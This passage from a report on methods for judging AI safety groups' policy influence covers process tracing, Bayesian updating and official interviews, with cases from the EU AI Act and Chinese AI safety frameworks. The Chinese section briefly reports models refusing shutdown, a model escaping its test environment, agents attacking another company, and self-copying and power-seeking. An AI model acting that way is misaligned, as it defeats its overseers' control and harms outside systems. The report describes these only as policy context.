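Groups tend to make broad claims, which are hard to test. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, recommends replacing "X influenced Y's policy" with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that officials used a named paper to write a particular document, which then led to a particular section of the policy. She also recommends testing at least a handful of competing explanations. An evaluator who investigates only the client's contacts may never learn that another think-tank sent the same official a similar paper.

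*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for a claim, which differ in whether the claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The examples below are for the group with the March paper.

| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The official attended the group's seminar |
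| Hoop | Still possible | Eliminated | The paper is older than the first draft with the duty |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely | The official emailed the group to ask for draft wording |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated | A complete drafting file names the source of every change |

Hoop tests can rule out some claims in minutes. Negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023, and CeSIA started in 2024, so CeSIA as an organisation can't be the reason the Act covers general-purpose AI. Its claim about the later Code of Practice passes the same test. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that evaluators rarely find doubly decisive evidence.

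Collier treats the four categories as a rough guide, because the same email can be strong or weak evidence depending on what else the evaluator knows. If the official asked thirty organisations for wording, her request to this one is a straw in the wind. In a 2019 addendum he also notes that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. The group's paper and the scandal could both have been causes, so evidence that the scandal had an effect doesn't necessarily count against the paper.

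### The Bayesian form

Bayes' rule puts numbers on the tests. Let $H$ be the claim that the group mattered, meaning that the clause would not be in the text without it, and let $E$ be a piece of evidence. Then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E \mid H) + P(\text{not }H)\,P(E \mid \text{not }H)}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that the group mattered is 0.3 before anybody looks at the drafting team's emails. A request from an official for draft wording is 0.6 likely if the group mattered and 0.1 likely if it didn't. If the evaluator finds such a request, the probability rises to

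$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.25} = 0.72.$$

If a thorough search finds no request, the two likelihoods become 0.4 and 0.9, and the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.12}{0.75} = 0.16.$$

The prior, or starting figure, should come from work on the baseline. If a clause had a 0.50 chance of passing with the group and a 0.35 chance without it, the prior is (0.50 − 0.35)/0.50 = 0.3.

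The figure of 0.1 is the hardest to estimate, because officials sometimes ask for wording after they have already decided on a clause. If they do this often enough that the figure should be 0.3, finding a request raises the probability only to 0.46. If the search would miss half of all requests, whether or not the group mattered, finding one still gives a probability of 0.72, but finding none gives 0.24 instead of 0.16. An evaluator with access to only some of the files therefore shouldn't conclude much from finding no request.

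Befani works through a similar example, in which one organisation may have shaped another's strategy. She starts from a prior of 0.5 and considers three pieces of evidence. The last column of the table follows from her figures.

| Evidence | Likelihood if there was influence | Likelihood if not | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly similar content | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
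| Large amounts of identical text | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Confidential drafts shared in advance | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.26 |

Similar content is a hoop test, so its absence nearly rules out the theory but its presence proves little. Identical text is a smoking gun, which strongly supports the theory if found but barely weakens it if missing. If similar content, identical text and an exchange of drafts all turn up, and are independent of each other, the probability that the theory is true is about 0.99. Befani points out that they aren't really independent, since an exchange of drafts makes similar content more likely, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

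The likelihoods of seeing a piece of evidence with and without influence are usually judgements, and people who want a theory to be true tend to set both too low. Underestimating how likely the evidence is without influence makes it look impressive when it turns up, while underestimating how likely it is with influence makes its absence look harmless. A funder can check for this by asking how often the same evidence turned up for groups that had no influence.

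Critics of Bayesian process tracing say that its users lack clear guidelines and overlook its pitfalls. *Understanding Bayesianism* replies to these criticisms, takes a much more positive view of the method, and explains how to handle more than two hypotheses. Both sides would presumably agree that a posterior of 0.72 is only as reliable as the prior and the two likelihoods used to calculate it.

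Another limit is that process tracing can show how and why a cause worked but not the net effect of an intervention, according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the development research institute IIED. An evaluator who defines $H$ as "the official used the paper" can give it a probability of 0.99 and still not know whether the clause would have existed anyway. Defining $H$ as "the clause would not have existed without the group" avoids this problem, but most documents are evidence of use, and few show what officials would have done otherwise.

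### Asking who mattered

A quicker method is to ask people who was influential. Political scientists call this measuring attributed influence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares it with process tracing and preference attainment (how close the outcome is to what a group wanted). A survey can ask groups to rate their own influence or each other's, or ask outside experts to rate all the groups. Surveys are fairly cheap, and respondents can take into account private conversations, media campaigns and other routes that leave no record.

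Surveys measure reputation, which can differ from actual influence. Groups may exaggerate their influence to impress members, or play it down so that opponents don't organise against them. In one of Dür's examples, NGOs working on EU trade policy complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of NGOs. Experts may just repeat what everyone believes, such as that big companies are powerful.

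*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about how companies influence AI policy in the US. Of these, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, meaning that companies steer which problems officials think about, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These counts show which routes experts consider common, but they don't show that any particular policy changed as a result. A similar study of safety groups would have the same limit. It would also have to include people who had barely heard of the groups, because otherwise it would only interview people who already thought them worth knowing.

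Dür argued that preference attainment tends to overestimate influence, while process tracing tends to underestimate it because researchers can mistake missing records for a missing causal link. Researchers can also disagree about what counts as influence. One case study concluded that an oil shipping forum had not been particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions, although it had blocked the compensation fund it opposed. That standard could understate the influence of a safety group whose whole aim is to secure a technical definition.

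He suggested combining methods. The EAR instrument, for example, does this by comparing a group's own view of its influence with the views of other key players, and then with the researcher's process tracing. To apply it to CeSIA, an evaluator could ask the group which of its recommendations had mattered, ask the drafters and other participants which of everyone's recommendations had mattered, and trace the recommendations on which the answers differed. It isn't clear from the instrument what to do if the three still disagree.

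### How general-purpose AI entered the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models are a good case for process tracing because many of the drafts are public and a safety group has described its part. Uuk (2026), head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that FLI and other stakeholders told the Commission in August 2021 that its proposal had no answer to general-purpose AI. According to his author biography, he "contributed to shaping" the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. FLI isn't one of the six groups in this report, but claims by those groups would need the same kind of test.

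The claim has four links: FLI raised the gap, the people drafting the law took the point from FLI, the text changed as a result, and the change survived until the end. The third and fourth require the text to have moved in the right direction, which it eventually did.

| Date | Step | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
| 29 November 2021 | Draft by the Slovenian presidency of the Council | Outside the law unless part of a high-risk use |
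| 13 May 2022 | Draft by the French presidency | Some duties if it may be used in high-risk systems |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Some duties, with details left for later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate, tiered duties for foundation models |
| 9 December 2023 | Provisional agreement | Basic duties for all providers, more for models with systemic risk |

The first link is fairly well supported. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's chronology, also dates the first calls for such rules to August 2021, although it doesn't name who made them. The Commission publishes the responses to its consultations, so an evaluator could check FLI's wording and count how many other respondents raised the same gap. If a dozen did, the drafters could easily have got the idea from someone other than FLI.

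People have read the Slovenian draft differently. Uuk presents it as the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* quoted the new article and welcomed it because regulating general AI was "on the table" for the first time. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) instead read the draft as an exemption, and the text supports that reading. The draft named the category, which later drafters could use, but a company wanting to avoid duties could have asked for exactly this wording. If FLI's warning reached the Slovenian drafters, it did not persuade them.

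The French presidency reversed this less than six months later. It replaced the Slovenian article with new ones that brought general-purpose AI into the law, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) documents. The stated reason was to share responsibilities fairly, an aim that does not depend on catastrophic risk. Without such rules, a small firm that built a recruitment tool on somebody else's model would have had all the duties, so these firms had good reasons of their own to want the change. Member states discussed the text in a working party on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

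The most important link is therefore what changed French officials' minds, and Uuk offers no evidence for it, such as an email, a meeting or a named official. His article establishes that the warning came before the rule. FLI's claim passes that hoop test, but so would the claim of anyone else who raised the issue in 2021.

Evaluators also have to consider rival causes. The best known is ChatGPT, but it came out on 30 November 2022, half a year after the French draft and six days before the Council adopted its position. As Uuk points out, ChatGPT therefore fails a hoop test as the reason the Council covered general-purpose AI at all. It remains a strong explanation for what Parliament did next. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, objected that the lead MEPs' plan to class such systems as high-risk would cover many activities that weren't risky at all.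 Parliament then settled on separate duties for foundation models in June 2023.

Parliament would therefore very probably have added rules for these models in 2023 even if nobody had warned the Commission in 2021. The early warnings probably did no more than speed up regulation, by getting the Council to accept some duties before ChatGPT made the subject urgent. That could still have been valuable, because governments find it harder to oppose a principle they have already accepted.

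Negotiators from the Council and Parliament met on the AI Act between June and December 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, and in November France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) says that lobbying by Mistral AI, a French start-up, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, was decisive. Mistral didn't exist when French officials wrote the 2022 draft of the Act. "The French government" is therefore too broad a category to treat as a cause of either stronger or weaker rules, and an evaluator needs to know which officials were responsible at each date.

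Industry had opposed the rules before. In a letter to the Czech presidency, which followed the French one, Microsoft saw no need for a specific section on general-purpose AI, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, but the Council kept the rules. Dür warns that a group can be influential by preventing a worse outcome, so the safety groups' largest effect might have been to stop governments from deleting the duties in late 2023. The Future Society's three Commission meetings in the last weeks before the deal are consistent with this, but they are only straw-in-the-wind evidence.

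The concept of "systemic risk" is another candidate. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, attributes the Act's treatment of it partly to the influence of AI safety thinking. A note from the presidency of the Council of the EU in late 2023 distinguished open-source models with systemic risk from those without it, and proposed an AI Office to oversee the new rules. But the drafters had other sources. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act already used "systemic risks" for the largest online platforms, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold based on computing power in October 2023. An evaluator would need the working papers from June to November 2023 to see who first combined these ideas.

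The drafts and their dates are on the public record, and so are several of the companies' positions. The evidence that safety groups changed the drafters' minds is the groups' own word and the order of events. Heymans and Heyman (2024), in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, found the same gap in research on AI policy generally, where writers often acknowledge that interested parties shape policy documents but seldom offer a method for investigating this influence.

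### Interviewing officials about the counterfactual

Only the people who wrote the French draft can say with much authority why they deleted the Slovenian article. In a counterfactual interview, a researcher asks them why they did so and what they would have written if a particular source had not been available.

The evaluator should use the documents to choose interviewees before asking the group for contacts. For the AI Act, the list would include officials from the Slovenian, French, Czech and Spanish presidencies, Commission staff who advised them, diplomats who attended the working party, and assistants to the MEPs on both sides. Dür warns that researchers tend to interview the people who are easiest to reach, which in the EU often means Commission officials in Brussels with a stake in one version of events. Company lobbyists who fought the rules are also worth interviewing, because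 they have no reason to flatter a safety group and may have noticed who was arguing against them.

Evaluators should also interview officials who rejected the group's advice. These officials can explain what they relied on instead, which is direct evidence about the baseline, and they can show how often the group failed. If the group approached ten officials and one took its advice, an evaluator who interviews only that one will overrate the group's methods, even if the one success was real.

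The questions should start with the decision and mention organisations only at the end. "How important was CeSIA's contribution?" tells the official which answer the interviewer is hoping for. A better sequence would be:

- How did this paragraph get into the draft?
- What did the previous version say, and what other versions did you consider?
- Where did the idea come from, and who else raised it?
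- What would the draft have said otherwise?
- Did you hear from any of these organisations? (The interviewer shows a list.)

Evaluators can use the answers to the fourth question to distinguish the ideas they most often confuse. "The same, but a few months later" describes acceleration. "The same, because two other groups had sent us similar text" means that each source was enough by itself. "Nothing, we hadn't thought of it" is the group's best evidence of impact, especially if the earlier drafts confirm it.

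People find it hard to imagine what they would have done, and they may give whatever answer seems reasonable. Interviewers can instead ask about a similar paragraph on which nobody sent suggestions. If the officials left that paragraph vague, they would probably have left the other one vague too without the organisation's suggestions. Interviewers can also show officials the actual drafts, because a tracked change from May 2022 will remind them of more than a general question about that year.

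### Blinding the interview

In the Qualitative Impact Protocol, which researchers at the University of Bath developed for evaluating development projects, neither the interviewers nor the people they interview know which organisation or project is being evaluated. In a village where a charity has supplied seeds, for example, the interviewer asks how a household's food and income have changed over several years, and why. Analysts who know about the project then sort the explanations into those that name the project or its activities, those that fit the way it was supposed to work without mentioning it, and those that have nothing to do with it, such as the weather.

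Interviewing villagers without telling them which charity is being evaluated is useful because those who mention it unprompted aren't trying to please it. This should also work with officials if the interviewer presents the study as research into how the Code of Practice was written and asks about several chapters. An independent evaluator would hire the interviewer and keep the client's name from both the interviewer and the officials.

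Complete blinding is unlikely in Brussels. A few dozen people negotiated each file, they know each other, and an official who hears three questions about loss-of-control risks can guess what sort of organisation is funding the study. Senior officials may also refuse to talk without knowing who commissioned it. As a compromise, the interviewer can tell officials that the client is a funder of policy groups, that the groups will be named after the interview, and that officials can then withdraw their answers. The funder has less interest than the groups in a flattering result.

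The list of organisations at the end of the interview can include a decoy, a real group that never took part in the process. If nine out of twenty officials say the safety group was useful and four say the decoy was, about four of the nine may have answered out of courtesy or confusion. Without the decoy, the evaluator would have reported that almost half the officials valued the group's advice.

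### Reasons to doubt what officials say

The first problem with interviewing officials about the AI Act is memory, because the French draft is now more than four years old. Dür notes that people impose later knowledge on earlier events and connect them into a story. An official interviewed today knows that ChatGPT came next and may remember worrying about large models in early 2022, even if their main concern then was fairness to small firms. Hindsight also favours organisations that have since become famous. FLI became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems, and an official could easily recall it as prominent a year earlier.

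Politeness and self-interest can bias officials' answers in opposite directions. Officials tend to be kind about a small nonprofit whose staff they like, particularly if they expect to meet them again. They also want to appear independent, so they may deny that any outsider influenced them. Politeness probably has more effect when an evaluator asks whether a contribution was helpful, and the wish to seem independent probably has more effect when the evaluator asks whether the official would have written something different without it. An evaluator who gets warm answers to the first question and denials to the second can't tell from those answers alone whether the group made a difference.

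An official's answer when asked directly whether a group mattered is weak evidence. Suppose the official would say yes with probability 0.5 if the group mattered and 0.2 if it didn't. If the prior probability that it mattered is 0.3, a yes raises it to 0.52 and a no lowers it to 0.21. It is stronger evidence if an official volunteers the group's name in a blinded interview. If the probability of that is 0.3 when the group mattered and 0.03 when it didn't, the same prior rises to 0.81.

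Credit from several officials is stronger evidence than credit from one only if their accounts are independent. Five officials who each credit the group on direct questioning would raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.98 if each had formed a separate view. If all five heard the story from the same colleague, the probability would rise only to 0.52, the same as for one official. Drafting teams are small and their members talk to each other constantly, so an evaluator should ask each person how they know.

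Confidentiality makes all of this harder to check. Most serving officials will speak only anonymously, and former officials may be free to talk but not know what happened after they left. If a group reports that "a senior official told us our paper was decisive", nobody outside can verify it. An evaluator can publish each source's role and the date of the interview, state which claims documents support, and let one person at the funder see the full notes. EU law gives the public a right to request documents from the institutions. The institutions can refuse when disclosure would undermine their decision-making, but this argument should be weaker for documents about a law adopted in 2024.

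### Advisory councils and private consultation in Japan and Korea

Advisory councils are the natural place to start in Japan. Ministries appoint professors, company representatives and others to them, while ministry staff act as the secretariat and write most of the papers. For the AI Promotion Act, the important bodies were the government's AI Strategy Council, formed in May 2023, and a study group under it that published an interim report in February 2025, the month the bill went to parliament.

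The secretariat's papers make process tracing easier than in Brussels, where drafts often circulate without explanation. If a member raises loss of control at one meeting and the next version of the report mentions it, the minutes record both the suggestion and the change. An evaluator of ALIGN could look for members with links to the network and compare what they said with the changes to the report. The rival explanation is that the secretariat had already planned the change and encouraged a sympathetic member to ask for it.

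Minutes may not show who influenced a decision, because Japanese officials commonly settle matters in private before a formal meeting, a practice called *nemawashi*. They visit council members individually, explain the draft and adjust it to avoid open disagreement. A member can therefore influence the text without speaking at the meeting, and a dramatic speech in the minutes may come from someone who had already lost the argument. Interviews have to cover these visits as well as the meetings, including which draft the member saw, what she asked for and whether the text had changed by the day of the meeting.

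Some of this leaves written traces. Since a 2017 scandal over officials' handling of records, government guidelines have told them to keep a record of meetings that affect policy, including those with outsiders. These records aren't routinely published, but anybody can request them under Japan's information disclosure law. Officials can withhold material that would harm frank discussion, so a request might produce little more than a date and a list of names, but that would still be enough for a hoop test.

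The right person is also hard to find because Japanese ministries move career officials to new posts every two or three years. Whoever drafted a guideline in 2023 is probably working on something else. They may be more willing to talk as a result, and they no longer need the group's help. But interviews often depend on an introduction, and if ALIGN provides it, the official knows who the client is. It would be better for a university researcher with no connection to the network to make the introduction.

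In Korea, the records are most useful for studying the stage before the vote. They include the committee minutes and the nineteen bills that were combined into the AI Basic Act. An evaluator can look for the first bill that contained a given clause and interview the aide who handled that bill, who should know where the text came from. Some aides have changed employers since the 2024 election, but each bill still shows its date and the names of its sponsors.

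The computing threshold for the largest models is a better test of private consultation because the government set it in a decree after the vote. The science ministry drew on outside experts for the detailed rules and published a draft for comment in late 2025. To check a group's claim to have shaped the number, an evaluator would ask the experts what figures the ministry brought to the first meeting. If $10^{26}$ was already among them, the likely source is the American executive order, which used the same figure two years earlier.

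## Judging influence on Chinese AI policy

Council minutes and committee records, which an evaluator can at least read in Tokyo or Seoul, are scarce in China. Chinese officials and advisers also have reasons to keep quiet about who persuaded whom.

### Why the Brussels methods carry over badly

China has no lobbying register, and officials have no general duty to publish their meetings. Ministries often post draft rules and invite comments, but they rarely publish the comments, and then usually only as a summary of selected points. Outsiders can therefore compare a submission with the final text only if the organisation that wrote it shares a copy.

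It is also hard to see who drafts Chinese AI policy. The main official document on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued every September since 2024 by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which is also an office of the Communist Party. The national emergency response centre for computer networks led the work on the second edition, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). For the third, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names a CAC research academy and a CAC data centre, but describes the other participants only as specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. An article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), puts the total number of participants at 26. Outsiders can't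 tell who proposed what, as they can in the European Parliament, where MEPs table amendments under their own names.

Experts give much of their advice in private. Professors and think-tanks send leaders internal reports (*neican*) that the public never sees, and scientists sometimes brief the Politburo, the party's top leadership. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, covers private meetings between the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Chinese officials, and mentions a warning about loss of control from a scientist who had briefed the Politburo. An evaluator can learn that such meetings happened, but not what the listeners did afterwards.

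Appearing to have been persuaded by foreigners can also damage an official politically. In a commentary for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, the lawyer 李頴彰 (2026) described American calls to slow AI down as a way of keeping China behind, and stressed that China had developed its own account of the risks. *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global*, in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes an unnamed expert on Western "double standards" over AI security. An official who credited a foreign-linked group with influencing policy would give rivals something to use against him. The group has no reason to embarrass him by claiming that influence, because it wants to keep meeting him.

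Silence from Chinese officials is almost worthless as evidence that a group had no influence. Suppose a group has a 0.3 prior probability of having influenced policy, and officials never credit a group that didn't. If Brussels officials publicly credit 30% of the groups that did, hearing nothing lowers the probability to 0.23. If Chinese officials credit 2% of them, hearing nothing lowers it only to 0.296.

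Text comparison can mislead because Chinese officials repeat leaders' set phrases. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for the same three things in the same order. An evaluator has to exclude any wording that matches leaders' earlier speeches. This removes a lot of text, along with evidence of any influence an adviser had on the speeches themselves.

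### Concordia AI

Concordia AI (安远AI) is the clearest case of a non-hub organisation working on Chinese policy. Ng (2024), one of its staff, described it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Its founder and chief executive is Brian Tse (谢旻希).

The easiest claims to find are about outputs. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the archive of its English newsletter, lists regular policy briefings, a 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report and an update to its platform for monitoring risks from advanced models. Concordia doesn't seem to have claimed publicly that it got a particular clause into an official text, so its claims are more modest than Segerie's about the Code of Practice and there is less to test.

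Other documents confirm that Concordia has access and respectable partners. It wrote a framework for managing risks from the most advanced models with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, according to the notes to *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Tse. It runs its own forum at the World AI Conference, where the 2026 speakers included Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance. The Economic Information Daily, a state newspaper, reported in its article on the forum, *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026), that Concordia's platform tracked more than 80 models from 16 companies for five kinds of risk, including loss of control. The article is good evidence that Concordia is welcome at a state-backed event, but it doesn't mention any official body using the platform.

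Concordia's most plausible route to influencing policy is through Shanghai AI Lab. In July 2025 the lab helped present safety commitments for Chinese AI companies, alongside Tsinghua University and two state research institutes. According to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, the text added the prevention of frontier AI risks to an industry pledge from December 2024. Concordia and the lab published their framework the same month. Perhaps Concordia's staff influenced the lab's researchers, who then influenced the commitments, but there is no public evidence for either step. The lab had its own safety researchers and might have pressed for the addition without Concordia.

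A draft report that Concordia AI published in July 2026, on how governments should respond to emergencies caused by frontier AI, may provide a better test of its influence. China's existing standard on AI emergencies does not explicitly address frontier risks, as Concordia's *AI Safety in China #23* noted. If a revised standard does, an evaluator will at least know that Concordia's proposal came first, and can check which other bodies had asked for the same change.

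Much of what English-language readers know about Chinese safety policy comes from Concordia AI, so an evaluator who relies on its newsletter is relying on the organisation being evaluated. The newsletter does report unwelcome facts. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority. Concordia may also influence foreigners' view of China more than it influences China, and foreign officials could talk freely about that.

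### A Beijing institute and a foreign forum

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is closer to the state than Concordia. Its dean, Zeng Yi, sat on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which published ethical norms for AI in 2021. He also worked on the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which called for research on the risks of superintelligence. His committee seat is firmer evidence of influence than anything available for Concordia. But it is evidence about Zeng himself, and he did this work before the institute existed. He would probably still be advising officials without it.

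The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit based outside China, organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists meet and sign joint statements. In March 2024 a group that included Zeng and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao agreed in Beijing on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including seeking power and copying or improving themselves without human approval. Another meeting produced the "Shanghai Consensus" in July 2025.

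The signatures are public, so an evaluator can confirm that prominent Chinese scientists endorsed these positions. The evaluator would have to infer that the scientists raised them with officials, and also that they wouldn't have done so without the forum. The forum invites people who already worry about advanced AI, just as a Brussels group tends to meet friendly MEPs. Zeng, for example, had put his name to concerns about superintelligence five years before the Beijing meeting. The forum may have made such views easier to express by showing that foreign scientists shared them, but it could equally have made them look foreign.

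### A domestic explanation

Chinese officials could have become worried about advanced AI without any of these three organisations. Chinese computer scientists were writing about the subject early, and the leadership listened to some of them. Gao Wen, who briefed the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper in a Chinese Academy of Engineering journal on the dangers of artificial general intelligence.

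Standards bodies and state institutes also have their own continuing work on AI safety. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, presents the approach in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) as a continuation of its 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI and its 2022 safety framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think-tank, described the second edition of TC260's framework as a comprehensive statement of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks.

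State security concerns account for other parts. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI, as reported in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. Political security came first, followed by cyberattacks and leaks of secrets. Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* noted that Chen did not mention human extinction. TC260's third edition shares some of these priorities and lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk, which AI safety groups are unlikely to have requested. But fear of rumours and spies is unlikely to explain the material on AI systems that copy themselves. The scientists are a more likely source.

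### Dating the loss-of-control wording

The framework's passages on loss of control are the best place to test these explanations, because three editions exist and the dates of earlier texts are known.

| Date | Text | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI development plan | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable |
| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Research on risks from superintelligence |
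| 2021 | Paper by Gao Wen and colleagues | Danger that AI develops a consciousness people can't control |
| Sept 2021 | Science ministry committee's ethical norms | AI must always remain under human control |
| 2023 | Concordia's first *State of AI Safety in China* | Survey of Chinese safety work |
| Feb 2024 | TC260's requirements for generative AI services | Caution over AI that may deceive people or copy itself |
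| Mar 2024 | Red lines agreed at the Beijing dialogue | No self-copying without approval, no seeking power |
| Sept 2024 | Framework, first edition | AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| Sept 2025 | Framework, second edition | Sudden "leap" in intelligence; principle of preventing loss of control |
| Sept 2026 | Framework, third edition | Self-improving AI; examples of models refusing to shut down |

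The first edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), presents itself as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023. That initiative had already repeated the 2021 norm on human control, so the general principle can't have come from Concordia's reports or the forum's dialogues. The formula was already a stock phrase when Xi used it in July 2026.

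The detailed loss-of-control scenario is newer. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes the September 2024 framework as the first to explicitly include a future loss of control. The 2021 paper is a Chinese precedent for including self-awareness. TC260's own requirements included self-copying in February 2024, a few weeks before scientists agreed on red lines in Beijing, so it can't have come from those red lines.

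Outside influence is most plausible for the ideas of acquiring resources and seeking power. The Beijing statement had condemned power-seeking six months earlier, and Concordia was already active by then. But OpenAI's March 2023 report, one of the most widely read documents in the field, described an outside group's test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. Any engineer on the drafting team could have found both ideas without help. The claim that Concordia or the forum supplied them and the claim that the drafters read OpenAI's report both pass the hoop test on dates.

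Later changes are no easier to attribute. The principle of preventing loss of control appeared in 2025, five months after Xi's remarks to the Politburo. The 2026 edition describes a model that escaped its test environment and broke into real external systems. This closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face that July, and TC260 would have heard news of that kind without help from a safety organisation.

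China would very likely have had some official language on loss of control by 2026 without any of the three organisations. They may have affected when particular ideas arrived or how precisely the drafters expressed them. The dates are consistent with such an effect, but we can't estimate its size from them. Publication dates can also miss earlier influence, since Tse worked on AI governance before he founded Concordia and conversations usually start before reports are published. This matters more for the 2024 wording than for the 2017 plan or the work of scientists like Gao.

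### Whether the language binds anyone

Sceptics doubt that such wording counts as an outcome. The framework has no legal force and sets no deadline for compliance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a toolbox rather than hard law. The revision of China's Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but according to Concordia's newsletter it placed no new binding duties on developers. China has discussed a general AI law for years, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, reported doubts about when or whether a first draft would appear.

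The wording is also useful in diplomacy. A national network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, describes itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes, and an earlier Carnegie Endowment paper found that its main function was to represent China abroad. In September 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited the third edition, published the day before, when asked about American warnings on AI (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). Xi was due to meet Donald Trump later that month. If China uses safety language mainly to win an equal place in global rule-making, the baseline is higher still, because foreign pressure would have given it reason to use such language whatever Concordia did.

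A counterargument is that non-binding documents in China often become requirements in practice, so companies have reason to take a regulator's guidance seriously even where it carries no fine. Another OhmyNews commentary, *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (2026), agrees that the framework isn't binding but says the CAC uses its risk categories in safety assessments and when companies register generative AI services. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that ask developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and say that users should keep the final decision.

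This reply works for today's agents but is much weaker for catastrophic risk, where the third edition contains only a promise to study guidelines that countries could agree on. A group that helped to put loss of control into the framework in 2024 may have contributed to the 2026 guidelines for agents. A funder could reasonably value that, but shouldn't count it the same as a duty that a regulator can enforce. The rapid spread of agents, several of which had already misbehaved, could also explain the guidelines.

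### Gathering evidence without endangering anyone

Counterfactual interviews with serving officials are probably too dangerous for the officials. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data related to national security, a term broad enough to make questions about internal drafting risky. Chinese interviewers and sources would remain exposed after a foreign evaluator went home. Consent doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how the authorities will treat the conversation in five years.

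Several kinds of evidence are public. Chinese national standards, unlike most European ones, usually list the organisations and individuals that drafted them. The third edition of the framework also ends with acknowledgements, which confirm that someone took part but not that they were responsible for any clause. The CAC's website has published experts' explanations of the framework, and an evaluator should check whether those experts also took part in Concordia's forums or the international dialogues. Evaluators should search in Chinese and save dated copies, since pages can disappear.

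The framework's yearly cycle allows a stronger test. Each spring, an organisation could deposit with a trusted party abroad a list of the changes it has asked for, without saying whom it asked. Independent forecasters would then estimate how likely each change was, with decoys mixed in so that they couldn't tell which requests came from the organisation. Suppose the list has 20 requests and 6 appear in September. If the forecasters gave them an average chance of 25%, they expected 5, so the result is only weak evidence of influence. If the average was 5%, they expected 1, and the evidence is much stronger. Some of the excess might still come from inside knowledge, because an organisation that hears what the drafters are planning can request it.

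Foreign participants in the dialogues can describe what people discussed, provided the evaluator asks them not to identify Chinese colleagues and leaves out details that would. If a public report credits Concordia with a clause, even accurately, Concordia could lose the access it needs to do its work. The evaluator might give the funder the full assessment and publish only the methods and the public documents. The funder should then not give a claim extra credit for being secret, because an organisation that had changed nothing would have the same reasons for discretion.

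## Tracking the careers of training programme alumni

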